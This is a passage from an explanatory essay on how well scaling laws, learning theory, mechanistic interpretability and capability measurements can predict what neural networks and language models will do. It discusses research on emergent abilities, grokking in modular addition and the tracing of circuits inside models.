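where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which means a typical pass rate of 14%. If a thousandfold increase in compute cuts it to 0.5, the typical pass rate rises to 61%.

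The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast. But the method requires every smaller model to solve every problem at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. It can therefore forecast how reliable an existing ability will become, but not when a new one will appear.

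Some trends also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did much better, so anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have got even the direction wrong.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that large models had and smaller ones lacked. In simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion, so the threshold for one family would have been a poor forecast for the other.

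In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without a change to either. A model's failure is therefore weak evidence that a larger model of the same kind will fail, even when the failure has a plausible explanation.

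Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted them. Krakauer and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring a few internal variables that predict the behaviour. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that a sudden jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this stricter sense. They add that researchers have yet to apply that standard to most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed.

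*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of scoring rule. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
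|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Models with accuracies of 0.40 and 0.50 per step would probably both score zero on a test of 100 such problems. A researcher who looked only at final answers would see no progress from 0.40 to 0.50, then a rapid rise as per-step accuracy approached 1. Giving credit for each step makes the improvement visible throughout. Taking logarithms, as OpenAI did in its coding forecast, has the same effect because ln(p¹⁰) is 10 ln p.

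### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that on six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, but it did not let Wei and colleagues predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise. They also observed jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which have no steps to multiply together.

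Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. One smoother score was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Models began to improve markedly on both this score and ordinary accuracy only after their loss on general text had fallen below a certain value.

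If developers knew that value, they could use a scaling law to forecast when a model would reach it. But a developer whose models are all still above the threshold has no obvious way to find it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that researchers may find a smoother score only after seeing the jump, and that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. For instance, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Developers can convert a forecast of the smooth score into a forecast of the all-or-nothing score, but errors grow in the process. If a developer forecasts 95% accuracy per step and the model reaches 97%, the forecast for ten-step problems will be 60% and the true figure 74%.

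*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the scoring rule explains some of the reported jumps but not others. This seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model, but switching to a smoother score doesn't always remove the jump.

### How often task scores follow a curve

Most researchers who forecast task scores now look for a transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, that makes the scores fall on a straight line, and then extend the line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often such a line exists. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, followed no trend or were too noisy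 to extrapolate.

The same task can also behave differently in different studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a clearer trend where the losses varied more. The 39% therefore applies to one set of tasks under one set-up, and some of the failures may come from faulty measurement. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might overcome these difficulties.

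Comparisons between training texts are especially fragile. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Which collection seemed better at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a more recent overview, also describes the record of task forecasts as mixed. It cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that loss corresponds to ability if the training data stay the same, even when the size or design of the network changes. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' result, because even if two networks with the same loss have the same abilities, a forecaster may not know what abilities come with a loss that no network has reached.

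### Same recipe, different outcome

Developers usually train one network of each size, so a curve of scores against size may hide the effect of chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks of each size that differed only in their seeds. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well and others failing almost completely.

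This can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that a successful network scores 90, a failed one scores 5, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 40% | 39 | 5 |
| 4 | 60% | 56 | 90 |
| 8 | 80% | 73 | 90 |

The average rises by 17 points each time, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. A researcher who trained one network of each size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single sudden jump, and a 39% chance of seeing some network fail even though a smaller one had succeeded. This may explain a few of the irregular curves in Lourie and colleagues' study.

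In the addition experiment, too, the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually while the most common result jumped. Networks with only one layer never succeeded at 40 digits, so there was a real threshold, but it lay well below the size at which most networks succeeded. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the largest loss on any digit of an answer, so they were not a product of the scoring rule.

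Sometimes the clusters correspond to different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. A network that had learned English grammar would move the main verb's auxiliary, turning "the dog that can swim does bark" into "does the dog that can swim bark?" A network that had learned to move the first auxiliary would produce "can the dog that swim does bark?" Of 80 six-layer networks, most applied the grammatical rule every time, but some never did. Nobody could have told these networks apart by their scores on the training examples.

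The evidence from larger language models is weaker. Training them repeatedly would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took trained models, replaced some of the last weights with random ones and trained them further on news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the scores of models with half a billion weights split into two clusters, while models three times as large all scored around chance (25%) or better. The higher cluster of small models began at 25%, so success there mostly meant learning to answer in the required format.

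*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Pythia, a public set of language models trained from scratch with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models with 160 million weights learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Chance may therefore matter most for abilities that a model of a given size is only barely able to learn.

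The ability appeared with changes in the models' attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text affects the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. But they had chosen those heads for their effect on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

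The researchers used an artificial task to study more directly how hard a pattern is to find. The network was given a row of 0s and 1s and had to predict a second row, in which each cell was the sum of particular cells in the first, with 1 + 1 counted as 0 as in Rule 90. It could learn sums of three cells out of 16. With 32 cells, it could still learn sums of very few cells or nearly all of them, but not of an intermediate number. The number of possibilities may be part of the reason, since there are 560 ways to choose three cells from 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the network learned almost at once. Ordinary text has no single correct pattern of attention, so nobody can yet calculate in this way how hard a language task is.

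By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the training loss formed one smooth cluster across seeds. A developer can therefore forecast a network's loss accurately and still know only the probability that it will have a particular ability.

### A mechanics of learning

A scaling law describes a trend without explaining it. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is emerging that will explain such trends in deep learning, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict aggregate statistics, such as the loss or the typical behaviour of a layer, rather than individual weights or answers. Like Nguyen, they think the obstacle is the complexity of networks, not a lack of information about them.

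One part of their case is that researchers can solve some simple networks completely. The smallest example has two weights and the output w₂w₁x. Suppose that the right output is sx, that the typical input has size 1, that both weights start at the same small value and that training reduces the squared error in very small steps. The product a = w₁w₂ then follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is close to zero it hardly changes, because the right-hand side is close to zero too. Then it climbs quickly and levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches half of s after 3.5 units of time when s is 1, and after 1.3 units when s is 3. Andrew Saxe and others showed in 2014 that larger linear networks of this kind, started in a suitable way, learn the separate parts of a task one after another, strongest first. Learning can therefore be both sudden and predictable. But linear networks can compute only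 very simple functions, and researchers have solved only special cases of realistic networks.

Ordinary networks also show regularities that can be forecast. The loss near a good solution can be pictured as a valley, ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is how sharply the valley curves. A training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it began. Experimenters have found that when every step uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it should settle at about 200. The theory is less complete for training that uses a small sample of the data at each step, which is how developers train large models.

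### Choosing the learning rate

The clearest practical success is in forecasting the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Testing many rates on a large model is too expensive, and in the usual set-up the best rate for a small network is too high for a wider one, which has more units in each layer.

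A simplified unit shows why. Suppose it adds up n inputs of about size 1, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so their contributions largely cancel. But a training step moves all the weights in directions that push the total the same way, so if each changes by η, the total changes by nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 10 for 10,000. To keep the change the same, the developer has to divide the learning rate by the width:

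η = η₀/n

The full theory gives a rule of this kind, η = η₀ × widthᶜ, with the exponent c chosen so that the network neither diverges nor stops learning as it gets wider. According to Simon and colleagues, under every workable choice, the internal representations of a very wide network either stay almost fixed during training or keep changing. Developers want them to keep changing, and use a set of rules called the maximal update parameterisation to achieve this.

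Greg Yang and others tested these rules in 2022 on language models of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual set-up, but stayed nearly constant under the new rules. Developers can therefore find the best η₀ on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one.

This is a forecast about an intervention, based on an understanding of how the parts combine, as defenders of gears-level models would hope. It is narrow, because knowing the best learning rate doesn't let us predict what the model will be able to do. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

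### Physics, biology and psychology

One objection to learning mechanics is that people care about a model's behaviour, which the theory is too detailed to describe. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study networks at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect researchers to need all three, with mechanistic interpretability connecting the other two. This is a fair answer, but it implies that learning mechanics alone won't forecast most of what users and regulators want to know.

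Critics also point out that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that far more people now study them and that other sciences took decades as well. Another complaint is that theorists understand only networks much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, and learning-rate transfer supports this claim. Others say we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think we need both, because a network's behaviour depends on the structure of what it learns from. Some doubt that the work is worthwhile if AI systems will soon understand themselves better than we do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved, and argue that people will need a theory they can follow if they want to oversee AI systems.

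No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance. Some researchers trace the exponents to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Others trace them to the way networks pack many features into a limited number of units, or to tasks that consist of a few common skills and many rare ones. The network's design and the training method may matter too. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents from such facts as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. Until a theory can do this, developers have to measure the exponents by training small networks, much as astronomers used Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them. If developers change the data or the design, they may have to measure the exponents again.

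## Does finding the mechanism inside a network predict its behaviour?

Scaling laws and learning mechanics describe a whole network with a few averages. Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead look for particular computations inside the network, and their most complete success is with a small network that only does addition.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

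The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

From the network's weights and activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it treats numbers as angles, as people do when they read a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because 300° + 90° = 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°. The network starts by converting a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many places round the circle each step of one moves. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

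cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1 and all others score lower, but sometimes only slightly. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 places is nearly a full turn. The network avoids such near misses by adding the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five scores had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would total 1.4.

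Several tests support this account. The weights that produce the output match sines and cosines of the five frequencies almost exactly, and the formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The researchers also altered the network and measured its loss. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
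|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the output weights read | 5.27 |

The third row is the most impressive, because the network did better after losing everything that the explanation left out.

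Knowing that the network adds correctly, which is a description at Marr's computational level, is enough to predict the intact network's answers. The algorithm helps predict what happens when someone alters the network, and it explains why training on 30% of the pairs was enough for the network to get the others right.

### What the algorithm revealed about training

Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to trace how the network had learned. At each stage of training, they calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, and the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies. Both changed gradually before the jump in accuracy. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The circular algorithm formed between then and about pass 9,400, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only in the next phase, when weight decay, a penalty on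 large weights, removed the memorised answers.

This explains the jump in retrospect, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network. They say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) objects that these measures describe training only in outline, without explaining why the weights move as they do. The account does support some predictions about interventions. Weaker weight decay delayed the jump considerably, and networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalised. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks generalise sooner when researchers build in the circular geometry from the start.

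### A second algorithm for the same task

Networks can learn modular addition without using the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call that algorithm the clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some of them fixed attention so that every part of the input always counted equally. Those networks still learned to add, but by a different algorithm, which the researchers call the pizza.

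A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, or one o'clock. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, so the network can't tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The scores for an answer c are:

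clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), approximately

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. An intact pizza network still gets every sum right because it uses several circles, and numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by reducing a pizza network to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as the formula implies. With three circles, the pizza network got 91% of sums right, while a clock network got them all right. The two intact networks gave identical answers, so nobody could have predicted this difference from their answers alone.

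Networks with more attention were more likely to use the clock method, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for deeper networks. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers.

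The differences may be smaller at a coarser level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm in different ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that outputs its answers as images.

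Researchers sometimes miss a simple mechanism because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found only a few once it described each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can therefore multiply numbers by adding their exponents on a circle.

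### Forecasting behaviour on new inputs

In all these experiments, researchers explained networks whose behaviour they already knew. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what networks would do with a new kind of input.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of brackets. A network could learn to check only that a sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets (the counting rule), or also that the brackets were properly nested. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule gave perfect results in training. The researchers then tested the networks on sequences such as "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

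Before looking at those results, a forecaster could examine the networks' attention heads. In "())(", closing brackets outnumber opening ones after the third symbol, which breaks the nesting rule. Some heads consistently gave such positions either more or less attention than the others. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking nesting if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar sequences.

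No one-layer network had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the rule on the new sequences. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule on those sequences, 68% had such a head. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because two-layer networks tended to learn nesting anyway.

A better test used networks that were not used to fit the forecasting rule. The table gives the probability that a forecast ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

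| Basis of the forecast | Networks trained with familiar settings | Networks trained with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, forecasts based on those settings alone were the most accurate. When the settings were new, they became nearly useless for forecasting, while the network's internals still helped. Defenders of gears-level models would expect this, but the middle row complicates their case. Its statistics, such as the largest attention weight, have nothing to do with the nesting rule, yet a standard algorithm forecast slightly better from them than Li and colleagues did from their interpretation. Looking inside the network clearly helped, though perhaps not because anyone understood the mechanism.

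The heads could also predict a rule without supporting it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks whose heads had focused on rule-breaking positions in the new sequences followed the nesting rule less. Networks whose heads had focused on the other positions followed it more, so those heads had been interfering with it. They were useful for forecasting but not as a guide to intervention. This reversal appeared only when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the new sequences. A forecaster has only the familiar sequences, and when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on those, evening out the attention of either type tended to weaken the rule.

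The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, and its effect there was weakly correlated with its effect on new ones (0.24). An experimenter who tested only familiar inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that a head didn't matter. Eighteen of the one-layer networks classified the new sequences by their first bracket alone, a shortcut they had not relied on for familiar ones. The researchers discovered this from the networks' answers rather than their internals.

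They repeated the study with 79 networks that turned statements into questions, the task that Zhao and colleagues had used. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the grammatical rule fairly well, with a ranking score of 0.76, but removing the head changed almost nothing. In both studies, the researchers had many similar networks to compare and knew which rules to look for, two advantages that developers of large language models usually lack.

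### Tracing a language model's steps

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a way to trace computations inside much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers replace parts of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. This component represents the model's activity as features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph showing how the active features affect one another and the model's next word.

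Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, notes that Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, and found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Other graphs suggested that the model considered possible words well before it wrote them.

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check whether the original model works the same way by altering its features and watching the output. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to activate features for Texas and then answer Austin. If that is right, swapping the Texas features for California ones should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes an open-source tool that outsiders can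 use to run the same kind of test on models whose weights they have.

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the figure is little evidence of how many forecasts would have succeeded. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Researchers might use the Dallas graph to guess how the model would answer a question about Chicago, but they would have to check.

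Li and colleagues cite two later studies in which researchers predicted a model's errors from its internal workings. In a 2026 study, Wes Gurnee and others, including some of Anthropic's circuit tracers, examined how a model performs a counting task. They worked out from its attention patterns what kind of input should mislead it, as a visual illusion misleads people, and used this to confirm their account. In a 2025 study, Jing Huang and others found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than features without one. This makes it less likely that the features that cause behaviour usually differ from those that predict it, as they did in some of the bracket networks.

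### The case against the programme

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should put much less effort into finding mechanisms inside networks. They compare AI to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They conclude that AI researchers should also start from high-level properties.

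The comparison with meteorology supports choosing a suitable level of description, but not abandoning mechanisms. Weather models leave out molecules but still calculate how pressure moves air between grid cells. Nanda and colleagues likewise explained more than 200,000 weights in terms of a few angles. The analogy is also weak because a trained network's weights, unlike molecules, are not interchangeable, as Krakauer and colleagues' distinction implies. A good high-level summary of a language model may exist, but the success of meteorology is little reason to expect one.

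Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is that an explanation short enough for people to grasp must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, the model could presumably have been far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago.

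This is a convincing argument against a short account of everything a language model does. The addition network had a short explanation because addition has a short rule. But researchers can also explain one behaviour at a time, and a short explanation can reveal rare failures instead of hiding them. The one-line pizza formula identifies the pairs of numbers on which a damaged network will fail. Gurnee and others found misleading inputs in a similar way. Such explanations can't provide a complete list of failures. The bracket networks that switched to an unexpected shortcut on new inputs are a small example of what a list might miss.

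The third argument is the field's record, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider very poor.

| Method | Aim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Find what a single unit in an image classifier responds to | Units often respond to several unrelated things |
| Saliency maps | Highlight the parts of an image that affected the decision | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers |
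| Strongest examples for a unit in BERT, a language model | Find what the unit's favourite sentences have in common | The pattern vanished with a different collection of sentences |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | Find the units behind one task | It took months, and the account worked less well after a slight change in the task's format |
| Sparse autoencoders | Re-describe activity as a small number of active features | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

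The explanations of BERT and Chinchilla failed like a curve that fits old data but not new data. These failures are good evidence that researchers trusted explanations before testing them widely enough, but weaker evidence that no explanation would pass. The essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is fair if "returns" means reliable forecasts about large models, but it leaves out the small networks that researchers have explained well. The essay also doesn't discuss circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

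The last result in the table comes from Google DeepMind's own interpretability team, which gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025. The team has since moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks towards more pragmatic aims, such as methods that help with specific safety problems. In doing so, it conceded much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case. However, the simple baseline that beat the autoencoders was also a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. As with the bracket networks, the internals contained useful information, and a plain statistical method extracted it better than the more interpretable method did.

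Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour looking inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many units, including directions that correspond to traits. They point out that models often behave much as before after losing whole layers, so the organisation matters more than any single part. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate. These effects don't rule out a mechanism, but they make one harder to find by removing parts.

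### Many explanations of one network

Another problem is that several incompatible mechanisms may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

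The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network small enough to draw by hand.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that carry it out. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example:

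(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Interventions would affect the two algorithms differently. If both inputs are true and someone forces "a and b" to be false, the first algorithm's output changes to true. The second algorithm has no such step. Experiments of this kind do not always settle which algorithm a network uses, because an explanation must also say which units represent each step, and there are many ways to choose them. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 choices of units, including some for each algorithm, for which every intervention had the predicted effect.

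Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 adequate circuits.

Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This suggests that the difficulty arises partly because the task is so simple. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. A language model has far more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, but also far more parts from which to construct one. Méloux and colleagues don't claim that their counts apply to language models, but they say that anyone who expects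 the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

Rival accounts may still agree at a coarser level. Hu and colleagues report that several trained sparse autoencoders can differ in their individual features while the broader patterns those features span remain similar. They also cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although different components carried it out. They recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis and moving to a coarser level if only the coarser account is stable.

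### Judging explanations by their predictions

Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If two accounts of a network make the same predictions for every input and intervention of interest, a forecaster can use either. Li and colleagues take this view, which philosophers call instrumentalism. They treat the nesting rule as part of a scientific model of the network and consider it good enough if it forecasts well.

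A realist has a practical reason to want to know what the network is actually doing, because two accounts that fit every test so far may predict different results in the next case. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes judging interpretations by whether an experiment could refute them, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything new. Its example is a translation system that makes mistakes about gender. Part of the system might respond to a person's gender, or to their profession as a stand-in for it. Researchers could reproduce the evidence for either reading, but the two readings predict different behaviour on unusual sentences, such as one about a male nurse. Only tests on such sentences show which reading is right, and therefore what a developer should change.

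Hu and colleagues ask for similar precision about parts of a network. They want researchers to say what operation a component performs, then predict which later quantities will change when they disturb it and which will not. Showing that disabling the component changes the output is not enough, because many different roles could produce the same change. Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition network meets this standard, and Anthropic's Dallas experiment meets part of it for one prompt.

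## Can an AI system's measured abilities and traits predict what it will do?

People often predict what others will do without knowing anything about their brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett distinguished this from the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a device will work as designed. For example, a chess player can predict that AlphaZero will usually capture an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" that this will help. The same prediction works for chess programs with different code.

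One can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. One can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 °C and "believes" that it is colder, but this does not improve on the simpler prediction that the heating will come on below 20 °C. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is useful if it makes predictions about new cases more accurate than a simpler description would, or equally accurate with less effort. Such predictions also depend on the system being roughly rational, so they can cover its mistakes only if those follow a pattern.

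Developers more often describe AI systems by their abilities, such as skill at algebra, and by traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. These are also high-level summaries, and they are useful for prediction only if they carry over to situations where nobody has tested the system.

### Forecasting success from abilities

A test score alone is a poor predictor of success on a particular question. If we know only that a model gets 80% of a mathematics test right, we have to forecast an 80% chance of success on every question in it, however easy or hard the question is.

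In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions and models on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on.

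A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success, provided that the question demands no more than that level of anything else. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Suppose that its chance of success at demand level d is

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(4.3 − d)))

where 1.5, an invented figure, sets how steeply the curve falls. The model would then get 88% of questions right at level 3 and 26% at level 5.

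Unlike a test score, this ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. The model got 62% of the relevant science questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test repeated each level-5 question 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

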